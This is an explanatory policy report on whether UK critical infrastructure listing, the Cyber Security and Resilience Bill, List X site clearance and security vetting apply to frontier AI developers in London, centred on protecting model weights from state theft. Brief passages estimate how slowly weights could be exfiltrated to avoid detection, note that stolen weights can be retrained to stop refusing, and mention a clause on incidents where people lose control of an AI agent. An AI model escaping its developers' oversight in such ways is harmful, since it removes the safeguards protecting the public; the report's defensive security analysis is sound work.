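# Whether UK critical infrastructure and network security law reaches frontier AI developers

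## Frontier AI developers in London and the ways the state can secure them

The United Kingdom protects essential services, such as electricity, water and telephone networks, through a government list of sectors, official security advice and a handful of statutes. Their designers had utilities and hospitals in mind, not frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of these companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have staff in London. A foreign intelligence service would most like to steal a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Does British infrastructure and network security law require a London developer to protect its models' weights?

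UK critical infrastructure and network security law mostly does not reach frontier AI developers. No British statute in this field puts duties on a company because it trains frontier models, but parts of the regime may still apply to a developer indirectly. A model that customers reach over the internet might count as a cloud service, the data centre that houses the developer's chips may have duties of its own, and a contract for classified work brings security conditions for the premises where the work happens. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposed to such powers, argues that a developer could become a regulated "critical supplier" simply because an energy company or a data centre uses its model.

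Smith's argument concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025. The Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the main British cyber security rules for essential services. In a written answer in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the Bill does not specifically bring AI companies into scope. On 26 October the Lords added a clause permitting regulations on incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent (software that carries out complex tasks with little supervision). The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. No record of Royal Assent had appeared by 4 December 2026, so anyone relying on the Bill should check its status and final wording.

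### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain

Google DeepMind has by far the deepest roots in London. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014. Its researchers and engineers are now moving into a new Google building beside King's Cross station. Google's *Platform 37 and The AI Exchange* announced that the move would begin in the summer of 2026 and that the ground floor would include a free public exhibition space about AI. A physical security adviser would want to know about the public space early.

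Control of DeepMind has been shifting to California, though. In August 2026 Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its ultimate owner, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management and reports to Google's chief executive (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). He had moved from London to Google's Californian headquarters the year before. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the Financial Times, describes the change as a transfer of control over Google's AI work from London to Silicon Valley. Smith writes that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, while Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* calls DeepMind a homegrown success. They disagree mostly about whether a company's nationality depends on who owns it or where its staff work.

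The relevant legal entity is DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company. Its 2024 *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* describes a business that sells research and development services only to other companies in the Alphabet group, which brought in £1,325 million that year. Other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. DeepMind Holdings Limited, also British, owns the company, and Google LLC and then Alphabet Inc. sit above it in the United States. Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, rather than Hassabis, were the company's directors in 2024.

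OpenAI's British company works in much the same way on a smaller scale. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that OpenAI UK Ltd does research, development and other work for its American parent, which reimburses its costs plus a margin. Its income of £293 million in 2025 therefore came from the parent, not from British ChatGPT subscribers. Average headcount doubled in a year from 55 to 110, and research spending rose from £48.2 million to £117.8 million. Staff costs came to £258 million, or about £2.3 million a head (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). Much of that was share awards, but it still gives an idea of the kind of researcher OpenAI employs in London.

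Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in London. Its British company plausibly also sells services to the parent, but this is unconfirmed. The company's filings at Companies House are the place to check before applying any legal test.

### Where the people are and where the weights are

None of this means that any model weights are held in London. The office where a researcher works may be in a different place from the storage that holds the developer's master copies and from the data centres that answer customers' requests. Most customers use a model through a model API, an interface that passes their requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Those computers need the weights loaded in memory to produce an answer, so every data centre that serves a model is also a place from which someone could steal it. If the developer sells through another company's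 cloud, some of those data centres belong to the other company.

DeepMind's accounts are good evidence that the British company does not itself run the computers its models use. Its tangible assets at the end of 2024 were £176,000, less than the price of one rack of modern AI chips. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of roughly 840 kilowatts. That is plausible for large offices but far too little to train a frontier model. The absence of models from its balance sheet is much weaker evidence, because the company writes off research costs in the year it incurs them, so a model would not appear as an asset even if the company owned it. The accounts also do not rule out copies of model weights elsewhere in Britain, since another Alphabet company could hold them in a British data centre to serve nearby customers. Developers do not generally publish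 where they keep their weights.

London matters even when a model is held in another country, because a thief could reach the model through a researcher at King's Cross who can load it. The thief might target the researcher's password or laptop, or the researcher personally. How much London matters depends on whether a London account can read the weights, copy them out, or only send the model requests. The developer sets those permissions in its own systems.

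The corporate structure matters because a legal duty must apply to a particular legal person. Suppose a statute bound "any company that provides a cloud service to customers in the UK". DeepMind Technologies Limited has no customers outside its own group, so on the 2024 accounts it would probably not be covered, while whichever Google company sells the Gemini models to British businesses might be. A statute that bound employers would also exclude DeepMind Technologies and apply to a different Alphabet company. Whether the law applies to DeepMind can therefore depend on which company and which activity is in question.

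### What a state gains from a copy

The most obvious reason to steal weights is that they are expensive to make and easy to copy. Világgazdaság, citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at about $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion. Not all of that spending went on training, but much of what it bought is stored in files. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it at one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. An intruder who copied it at a hundredth of that speed to try to avoid detection would need between two and three weeks.

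A state that stole a model's weights would also avoid the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model through an API can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It has none of these controls over someone running stolen weights, who can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

Cyber operations show how useful its own copy of a frontier model could be to a state. Two British government pilots of frontier AI in its own cyber defence helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The same kind of search can find vulnerabilities to exploit. An intelligence service with its own copy of such a model could use it against another country's hospitals and ministries, and no company would have a log of it.

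Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the training code or the know-how for building the next model, and needs a lot of chips to run a large model for many users. A rival state would also want the code and know-how, and some of the know-how is in the heads of people who work in London. But a stolen copy is useful from the first day, and the developer can't revoke it.

### Keeping a secret and keeping a service running

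Security engineers call keeping a secret *confidentiality* and keeping a service running *availability*. Infrastructure policy has understandably focused mainly on availability, because people suffer when the power goes off. When the Lords debated the Bill in July 2026, Viscount Colville of Culross asked peers to imagine the food supply crisis that would follow successful attacks on one or two big supermarket chains, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cabinet changes 'could disrupt cyber security legislation'*. He was describing an interruption, which customers notice within hours and which ends when engineers restore the system.

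An intruder can copy a model's weights without interrupting the API, so customers have nothing to complain about. The harm may come months later, to people who may have no connection with the developer. A duty to report serious interruptions would not apply to such a theft, but a duty to keep systems secure could, if its wording also covers confidentiality. The exact definitions in each statute therefore matter more here than its sponsors' general purpose.

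The two aims can also conflict. Keeping spare copies of a model in several data centres improves availability, because one can take over when another fails, but the developer has to guard every copy. A developer that suspects an intruder may want to cut off its own servers until it knows more, and customers who depend on the model will experience that as an outage. A regulator that measured security by hours of uninterrupted service would slightly reward the developer for staying online when it should disconnect.

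### Listing, advice and duties

Ministers can add a sector to the list of critical national infrastructure (CNI) without legislating. CNI consists of assets and systems whose loss or compromise would, in the government's judgement, severely harm essential services or national security. Listing gives a sector a responsible government department and higher priority for the security agencies' time. Listing alone does not give anyone the power to inspect or fine companies.

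Advice is faster and more flexible. An adviser can talk to engineers about their systems, and an American parent company can apply what it learns in every country at once without disputes over whose law governs. But the company may decline the advice. At the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This voluntary approach works best where the developer already wants what the state wants. That is partly true of preventing the theft of model weights, since companies don't want their weights stolen either. But a company weighs the cost of security against its own losses, and leaves out much of the harm a hostile state could do to everybody else.

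That gap is the main argument for duties, which the state can impose by statute or obtain by contract. A statute can let a regulator demand information and punish breaches, provided that Parliament can define the companies it covers and the regulator can reach them. A contract needs no such definition, because the company agrees to the terms in return for the work, but it covers only what the parties put in it. For example, a London team that handles classified material for a ministry may have to meet strict conditions on its site and staff, while the weights of the company's commercial model are held in another country under no British conditions.

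### Who does what in government

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for most of this. Burnham abolished it soon after he took office. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the official fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from there, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, moved there too.

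AISI's testing depends largely on developers' agreement. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A government spokesperson replied that AISI and Anthropic continued to collaborate closely, and that AISI had just tested an OpenAI model before its release. Funding does not seem to be the constraint, since AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

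The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over cyber security and telecoms. Liz Lloyd is the cyber minister. Sector regulators enforce the existing rules on essential services, and Lord Birt counted twelve of them in the July debate. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over the Investment Security Unit, which screens company takeovers for risks to national security. A new OneGov Delivery Agency runs security vetting, the background checks on people who handle sensitive government material.

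The reorganisation left the two main advisory bodies inside the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises on cyber security and helps manage serious cyber incidents. It has warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, advises organisations on physical and personnel security, including the risk that an employee is working for somebody else.

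*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake, largely because the department could consider AI alongside other technologies and digital policy. The risk of stolen model weights partly supports that argument. A London developer that suspected a foreign service of copying a model would want help from the NCSC with the intrusion, and from the NPSA if an insider had been involved. AISI would know best what the thief could do with the model. Yet another department is in charge of the Bill. Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee, which he announced on 30 November and will chair, could coordinate these bodies, but a committee of ministers cannot give a regulator a power that Parliament has not granted.

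## The critical national infrastructure list and how a sector joins it

To add AI to the CNI list, ministers would only have to decide that some part of the AI industry meets the government's definition of CNI. The fullest current version of that definition is on NPSA's *Contact Us* page, updated on 8 January 2025.

### The two limbs of the definition

CNI consists of "critical elements" of infrastructure. An element can be an asset, facility, system, network or process, and the essential workers who run it count too. Its "loss or compromise" must be capable of causing at least one of two harms:

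- a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", taking account of significant economic or social effects
- a "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state"

The essential services limb sets the higher bar because the harm must be "major". It covers loss of integrity as well as interruptions, and expressly includes services where a loss of integrity could kill people. For example, if an intruder changes the chlorine dose at a waterworks that keeps pumping, the service is still available but has lost its integrity. The limb does not mention confidentiality.

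Under the national security limb, the harm need only be "significant", and it can come from a stolen secret or a broken service. Neither limb sets a numerical threshold, such as how many people must lose power or for how long, so much depends on officials' judgement.

The national security limb is fairly recent. In 2013, the UK government's summary of its sector plans defined CNI by harm to essential services alone. By April 2016, the definition in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the 2015-16 Sector Resilience Plans* (2016) had both limbs, in the words NPSA still uses. The Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) went back to a definition with only the essential services limb and put national security in the surrounding text. A theft of model weights is much harder to fit into that definition than into the one with both limbs.

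Both limbs also apply only to infrastructure, which NPSA describes as the systems a country needs to function and on which daily life depends. An AI laboratory isn't obviously one of these. But NPSA also counts some sites as CNI because they could endanger the public, even though no essential service depends on them. Its examples are civil nuclear and chemical sites.

### Thirteen sectors or fourteen

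The Cabinet Office's 2019 summary lists 13 sectors and the departments responsible for them. It is the most recent official document here that lists both.

| Sector | Lead department in February 2019 | On the list by |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | April 2016 |
| Civil Nuclear | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | April 2016 |
| Communications | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport; Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 2013 |
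| Defence | Ministry of Defence | April 2016 |
| Emergency Services | Home Office; Transport; Health and Social Care | 2013 |
| Energy | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | 2013 |
| Finance | Treasury | 2013 |
| Food | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2013 |
| Government | Cabinet Office | 2013 |
| Health | Health and Social Care | 2013 |
| Space | UK Space Agency | April 2016 |
| Transport | Transport | 2013 |
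| Water | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2013 |

Successive governments have since reorganised several of these departments, so the middle column shows how responsibility works but may not name the department a company should contact today.

The number of sectors became open to dispute in September 2024, when ministers added data centres and cloud services to the list as "data infrastructure". DSIT's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024) made them a sub-sector of Communications, which leaves the total at 13. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*, counted data centres as the fourteenth sector. NPSA's page gives the total as 13 in its heading but numbers 14 sectors in its list. This is probably due to an incomplete edit, because an older page by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI's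 *Critical National Infrastructure*, has the same introduction above a list of 13.

Some writers give the number of sectors as 12, but none of the official lists from 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2025 has 12. They may be thinking of the number of regulators, which Lord Birt gave as 12 in the Lords in July 2026. The safest wording is "13 sectors, with data infrastructure inside Communications".

### How sectors have joined

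The 2013 list had nine sectors. Four more had joined by April 2016, when the Cabinet Office described Chemicals, Civil Nuclear, Defence and Space as "newly designated". They probably joined in 2015, since the BBC's *Data centres as vital as NHS and power grid, government says* reported in September 2024 that the list had last changed nine years earlier, when space and defence were added.

Two of the four sectors, Chemicals (formerly called "Hazardous Sites") and Civil Nuclear, were producing resilience plans before they joined the list, so designation partly recognised work that departments were already doing. The other two, Defence and Space, started work on their first plans only after joining. A frontier developer that already takes advice from NPSA and the NCSC looks more like the chemicals industry before 2015 than like a newcomer.

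A minister has since explained, in the written parliamentary answer *Internet* (Clark, 2025), that listing a sector requires an assessment of its resilience and reliability "in performing its essential function to society and the economy". That function is fairly clear for cloud services, because other organisations run their systems on them, but for frontier AI officials would first have to choose one. If they chose answering customers' requests, they would assess how often the API fails. They would need to define the function quite differently for the assessment to cover whether a spy could copy the weights.

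### A list without an Act

Being on the list does not create legal duties, so a British company has to look elsewhere for any it has. The Secretary of State announced the data centre listing in a written statement to Parliament on 12 September 2024. MPs did not vote on it, and it did not amend any statute. The Australian regime, by contrast, rests on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers particular sectors and classes of asset, according to *Adapting to Evolving Threats*, Critical 5's comparison of five allied countries. An Australian company can therefore check the Act to see whether it has duties.

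The chemicals industry shows that a sector can be listed without a matching duty. The Cabinet Office wrote in 2016, just after the industry joined, that regulation did not require it to be resilient. Chemical companies did have to follow strict rules on preventing major accidents, but those rules applied because of the substances on their sites, regardless of the listing.

Cloud services are an example of the reverse. According to Clark's answer, they had been subject to the NIS Regulations since 2018, six years before they joined the list. By contrast, ministers needed new legislation to add regulatory oversight of data centres. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* that the government had designated data centres as CNI and was "legislating through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill" to introduce that oversight.

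The BBC reported that listing would give data centres extra government support during a major incident, and DSIT expected to understand the industry better and have closer contact with it. CNI organisations are also among NPSA's core customers. A company could accept all of this without taking on a legal obligation. But it might still oppose listing because ministers who have publicly called an industry critical will find it easier to ask Parliament for powers over it later. The government introduced the Bill fourteen months after it listed data infrastructure.

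### From a sector to a protected asset

Only the assets and systems in a listed sector that meet the definition are critical, and the lead department has to identify them. In the energy sector, for example, a control centre for the national grid might meet the definition while a substation that supplies a few villages does not. An older Cabinet Office scale graded assets from 0 to 5 by how severe their loss would be, but departments may no longer use it.

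Departments also write a yearly plan for each sector, with help from the owners, regulators and security agencies. The plans grew out of Sir Michael Pitt's review of the 2007 floods and originally dealt with flooding. In 2015 the government widened them to cover all hazards and security threats. The method still reflects flood planning. The Cabinet Office divides it into resistance, reliability, redundancy, and response and recovery. Only resistance, which includes physical, personnel and cyber security, would do much to stop someone stealing a model, and redundancy would create more copies to guard.

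The owners, most of which are private companies, still make the daily decisions. A 2018 report by a joint committee of the UK Parliament, *Cyber Security of the UK's Critical National Infrastructure*, cited a 2011 estimate that private owners held as much as 80% of CNI. Private ownership is therefore no reason to leave a frontier developer off the list.

The government classifies the full plans and publishes only summaries, which do not identify the individual assets it considers critical. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that officials already treat one of a frontier developer's systems as CNI under Communications, Government or Defence. The absence of an AI sector shows only that ministers have not singled out AI as an industry. NPSA tells organisations that think they are responsible for CNI to approach their lead department, but a frontier developer has no obvious one unless it runs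 data centres or cloud services.

### Testing a developer: an outage

If the API for a widely used model failed for two days, programmers and call centres would notice immediately, but the essential services limb depends on the effect on hospitals, water companies and similar services. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a December 2026 paper by the technology trade body techUK, describes AI as already helping energy, water and transport systems to forecast demand and detect anomalies. Many of those jobs suit small specialised models, which would keep working if a frontier developer's API went down.

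The effect of losing a model depends on what the operator would do without it. A control room that uses it to draft reports can have staff write them instead. If the model schedules repair crews and the people who used to do that have left, losing it for two days could be serious. Some customers could switch to another developer's model, an option they don't have when the electricity fails, but switching takes time and the replacement may behave differently.

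If dozens of operators, such as hospitals and water companies, rely on the same model, an outage would affect them all at once. The combined harm could be "major" even if each operator's dependence looks minor and no single department would have noticed the harm in its own sector. techUK asks the government to map where AI is in use across CNI and who is responsible for it. Until someone does, a department can't say with confidence whether an outage would cause major harm. On present evidence, a two-day failure would probably fall short of the definition, but that could change if the developer wins more customers.

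A permanent loss of access is a stronger case. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that the United States government has shown it can have American models withdrawn from service, and treats this as a threat to British CNI in particular. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* sees an American export control directive as a sign of Washington's control over AI laboratories. If British cyber defenders came to rely on a model and then lost it for months, while attackers kept theirs, the case would fit the national security limb well. In October 2026, the AI minister called Britain's dependence on technology developed abroad "a question of national security", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

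But none of this makes a London research office critical. The outage would come from losing the servers that run the model or the staff who keep them running, and many of both may be abroad. Listing the office also would not prevent a decision in Washington.

### Testing a developer: a theft

Now suppose an intruder copies the model's weights without disrupting the API. The essential services limb hardly applies, because every service that uses the model is still available and nobody has tampered with it. The theft could meet the definition only indirectly, because the thief might later use the model to attack a hospital. The definition covers what a compromise "could result in", and it doesn't limit the number of steps between the compromise and the harm. Officials would probably resist reading it this broadly, since any sufficiently dangerous hacking tool would then count as infrastructure.

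The national security limb fits much better. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a January call for information, lists theft of model weights first among the attacks it describes, and treats secure AI as a matter of both national security and economic growth. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI development is a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power and aviation. But the paper is about American incident reporting and "security-critical" is a category of its own making, so it is stronger evidence that theft would be harmful than that a laboratory is infrastructure.

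The best argument for treating model weights as infrastructure is the exception for dangerous sites. A chemical works can be on the list because of what might escape from it, and weights are dangerous in a somewhat similar way. But the comparison fails on location. A chemical leak in Cheshire harms people in Cheshire, so guarding British sites protects British people. Guarding a copy of the weights in London achieves little if a thief can steal the same weights from a server in Oregon.

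The definition's reference to essential workers could matter more in London than its reference to assets. Suppose a researcher at King's Cross can read the weights of Google DeepMind's best model. If a department classified the system that stores them as CNI, she could count as one of the people who run it, and NPSA's advice on insiders and hostile approaches would suit her employer's needs. It is unclear from the published wording whether a British department can classify a system whose storage is abroad.

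Classification would also go out of date quickly. A power station stays critical for decades, but a model that a foreign intelligence service wants this year may be worth little to it in two years, once rivals have published something as good. Nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has already published. A department would have to decide which models counted as critical and keep revising that decision.

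Stealing the weights of a leading model would probably cause the kind of harm described in the national security limb. Ministers could decide either way on whether the weights are infrastructure at all.

### Proposals to list AI

As of 4 December 2026, no minister or parliamentary committee appears to have proposed a separate AI sector. When an MP asked whether the government considered large-scale AI and data centre infrastructure to be of strategic national importance, Narayan's answer in January was about data centres. Clark had answered similarly in July 2025, saying on Parallel Parliament that the government was securing AI infrastructure by listing data centres and creating AI Growth Zones. In a June 2026 answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office discussed AI in connection with cyber threats to CNI. The closest thing to a parliamentary proposal, a Lords amendment recorded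 by UK Parliament, would not have affected the CNI list. It was tabled to probe whether the NIS Regulations would cover generative AI models.

The fullest case for listing AI comes from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which proposed in August 2026 that the United States make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector. CyberScoop reported that the group's definition of the sector includes frontier model designs and model weights as well as data centres and chips. The group argues that AI is already so closely connected to other critical sectors that one attack could spread across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). It also expects designation to make federal resources available for security. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to lead, but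 choosing a lead agency would be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

Britain would have the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one because the break-up of DSIT separated AI strategy from cyber security. That could equally be a reason to add AI to the list, since a lead department would at least make one minister answerable for whether developers were protecting their model weights.

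The government says it prefers existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. A minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026, in the debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (reproduced by Westminster Brief), that those regulators were "best placed to know what those risks are". This approach works well for outages, because the energy regulator knows better than an AI department what happens when a control room loses an AI tool. But it works poorly for theft of model weights, because the weights belong to a company that may have no sector regulator, and the eventual victims could be in any sector or none.

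Ministers may not need to add a new sector to act on the theft of frontier model weights. Cloud infrastructure is already on the list, so the department responsible for it could treat particular British systems that hold those weights as critical, and arrange help from NPSA and the NCSC. It could do so in confidence, and the developer could refuse the help.

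## List X and security vetting for private companies

A developer that wants a classified government contract must accept its security conditions. This is the oldest way the British state imposes security requirements on private firms. A company that will keep secret government material on its premises needs a *facility security clearance*, formerly known as "List X", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page. Each clearance covers one site rather than the whole company. *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities* (2018) notes that a large defence contractor may have several cleared sites. A developer could have one cleared building in London and none elsewhere.

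The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for defence work. Each department approves its own suppliers against a common government standard, so an intelligence agency's procedure may differ somewhat from the one described here.

### How a site gets its clearance

The government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. A company needs a clearance only if it will hold material on its own premises that is classified SECRET or above, or CONFIDENTIAL or above if the material comes from an international partner. If its staff read SECRET files only inside a ministry's building, the company's own office is not covered by the rules, but the staff will need vetting.

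A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. It needs a sponsor, usually the government body placing the contract. A cleared contractor can also sponsor a subcontractor if that body agrees. NATO and governments that have a security agreement with Britain can be sponsors too, so an American defence contract could lead to a British clearance for a London office if the Pentagon wanted classified work done there.

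Companies without a clearance can still bid, and the ministry is not allowed to favour rivals that have one. But the winner can't receive the contract until its site is cleared. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), the unit that approves defence suppliers' sites, first checks with other organisations that the company is reliable. One of its advisers then reviews the building and the way the company manages security, and advises on improvements. The assessment is free, but the company pays for the building work. If ISAC refuses the clearance, it may be unable to tell the company why. After the contract is signed but before any classified work starts, the adviser returns and may ask for more barriers or alarms.

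ISAC can give provisional clearance to bidders that need secret material on site before they can submit a tender. A subcontractor needs full clearance before it receives anything marked SECRET, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified MOD Programmes* (2026).

The company must also make one board member responsible for security and appoint a facility security controller to manage it from day to day. A personnel security controller decides which employees to put forward for vetting. One person can do both controllers' jobs. The board member and the controllers must be British, or dual nationals with British nationality, and must pass vetting themselves. The company also needs a cyber security officer, for whom the Ministry of Defence sets no nationality rule.

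ISAC visits a cleared site every two years, or every year if it holds TOP SECRET material. A company can lose its contract and clearance over a serious lapse, which can also lead to prosecution under the Official Secrets Act or the National Security Act. When the contract ends, the ministry has the classified material removed or destroyed. The company then has no reason to hold a clearance, so the state controls its security only while the classified work lasts.

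### British directors and American owners

At least half of the company's directors must be British and live in the UK; dual nationals count as British. If exactly half meet this test, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may insist on a British majority if the contract concerns CNI or the site will hold a lot of classified material. DeepMind Technologies had two directors in 2024, so it could have met the ordinary rule with one British director who lived in the UK and served as chair. A company can also meet the rule through a "UK Management Board" instead of its legal board of directors.

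ISAC then checks whether a foreign owner has the power to direct the company in a way that may be contrary to British national security, even if the owner has never used that power. It considers any record of espionage against the UK or unauthorised transfer of technology, how sensitive the material is and how much control the owner has. The ministry treats foreign ownership as a risk to manage, so American ownership would not automatically prevent a London developer from getting a clearance. American law may still impose competing duties on the parent company.

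A cleared company must report changes that could affect its security, including any change of director, any share purchase that takes a foreign investor to 5% or more, and the appointment of anyone who isn't British to a job with influence over who works on classified projects. If DeepMind had held a clearance in August 2026, it might well have had to report the transfer of its daily management to California. Cleared suppliers also count as "critical suppliers to government" under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which ministers screen takeovers.

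### The levels of vetting

Each person at a cleared site still needs vetting at a level that matches their access to classified material. The table follows the official guide *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024. Its last column gives the longest that staff at cleared sites can go before a formal review.

| Level | What it checks | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL material; supervised access to SECRET in exceptional cases | None stated |
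| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | BPSS, plus a questionnaire, company records, spent convictions and MI5 records | Unescorted access to some sites at risk from terrorism; material useful to terrorists | 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | The CTC checks, plus credit and financial history | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and enquiries with referees | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET | 7 years |

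BPSS is a pre-employment check that the employer carries out, not a formal clearance. SC and DV also have enhanced versions for a small number of posts.

Individuals can't apply for vetting themselves, just as companies can't apply for a site clearance. UKSV, the government's main vetting body, returns any application that lacks a registered sponsor, according to its *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance for sponsors. At a cleared company, the site's security controller has to approve each sponsor's account. The sponsor must confirm that the job needs a clearance, and a public body makes the final decision. The clearance belongs to the sponsoring authority rather than the employee, according to UKSV's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance for applicants. A developer therefore can't have its whole research staff vetted just because it wants to know more about them.

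Relatively few vetted posts are now open only to UK nationals, according to UKSV's *Vetting explained* (2025), although vetting officers ask about ties to countries with which Britain has difficult relations.

UK residence is often the harder condition to meet. According to AISI's *Careers* page, CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) gave a range of three to ten years, though a shorter stay was not necessarily a bar. The vetting body needs records to check, and recent arrivals have few in Britain.

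A researcher who moved from Toronto to London last year would therefore struggle to get SC in time for a new contract, and might have to wait most of a decade for DV. OpenAI's fast-growing British company may have quite a few people in her position, though its accounts don't show how many came from abroad. AISI avoids some of this difficulty by not requiring vetting for every role. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work.

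### A SECRET contract in a London office

Suppose the Ministry of Defence hires a London developer to adapt its commercial model for summarising SECRET intelligence reports. The developer sets aside half a floor of its office for the work.

The rules cover that half floor but not most of the rest of the building. The company must still keep anyone without the right clearance, including its own staff, away from the material. The project team could not expect to work from home, because the ministry rarely allows remote work on SECRET material.

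The rules also cover the backups, the summaries the model produces, and the computers that hold the reports. The developer would probably build a separate network with its own chips, since it could hardly put SECRET reports on servers that uncleared colleagues in California administer.

The engineers who read the reports would need SC clearance, as would any system administrators with uncontrolled access to the system's contents. The ministry and the company's personnel security controller agree on the list of people. A chief executive who never sees the material could stay off the list, as could the researchers who trained the original model, even if they have full access to its weights.

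Whether the weights are classified, and at what level, depends on the Security Aspects Letter, in which the ministry lists each classified part of the work and its level. The company's special obligations take legal effect only when the ministry has notified it in writing, and the company must sign an acknowledgement before it starts work. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) gives the example of a radio transmitter whose frequency is SECRET. While the parts are in storage, only those from which someone could work out the frequency need protection, but the whole transmitter is SECRET once assembled.

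The same reasoning applies quite well to a model. Engineers can adapt a model by training a small add-on file and leaving the original weights unchanged. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a thief might be able to recover passages of the intelligence reports from the add-on. The letter would probably classify both the add-on and the combined model as SECRET. The original weights contain nothing from the reports because the developer trained them earlier on other data.

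If the team loads a copy of the original weights onto the SECRET network, the same locks and guards would protect it as everything else there. The contract would give no extra protection to the identical copies in the developer's commercial data centres, and a spy could steal one of them without accessing any classified material.

Clearance largely protects the government's information, not the company's own secrets. The government owns both the classified material it gives a supplier and the classified material the supplier produces under the contract. The Ministry of Defence's standard conditions for OFFICIAL work leave a supplier free to use documents it created outside the contract. The ministry suggests that a supplier can use the same controls to protect its own technology, but leaves that decision to the supplier. A developer that has built one isolated network may find it easier to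 build a second for its commercial weights. It might equally move its best security engineers onto the defence contract and leave its commercial security weaker.

The one exception to the claim is that the same standard conditions require defence suppliers to have the ministry grade the security of defence technology they develop with private money. This covers both "derivatives", which depend on expertise from defence contracts, and "freelance" equipment of defence importance, which is developed independently of those contracts. An ordinary chatbot probably isn't equipment of defence importance, but a model trained to find weaknesses in military networks might be. If the ministry graded such a model OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher, the developer would need approval before agreeing to sell it abroad and would have to report any theft of its weights immediately.

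The condition gives aircraft, ships and vehicles as examples, and it is unclear how the ministry would apply it to a general-purpose model. It also binds only companies whose contracts already contain it. A developer wanting to keep its commercial models free of military grading would have a reason to refuse defence work, or to do it through a separate company.

### What outsiders can learn about contracts and clearances

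In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a Ministry of Defence contract for a secure cloud. Press reports valued it at £400 million, a figure best confirmed in the official contract notice. Google Cloud, not DeepMind Technologies, deals with the ministry, so any clearance for the work would belong to the sites where Google Cloud carries it out. The contract is not evidence that anyone at King's Cross handles SECRET material, or that the commercial Gemini weights have any special protection.

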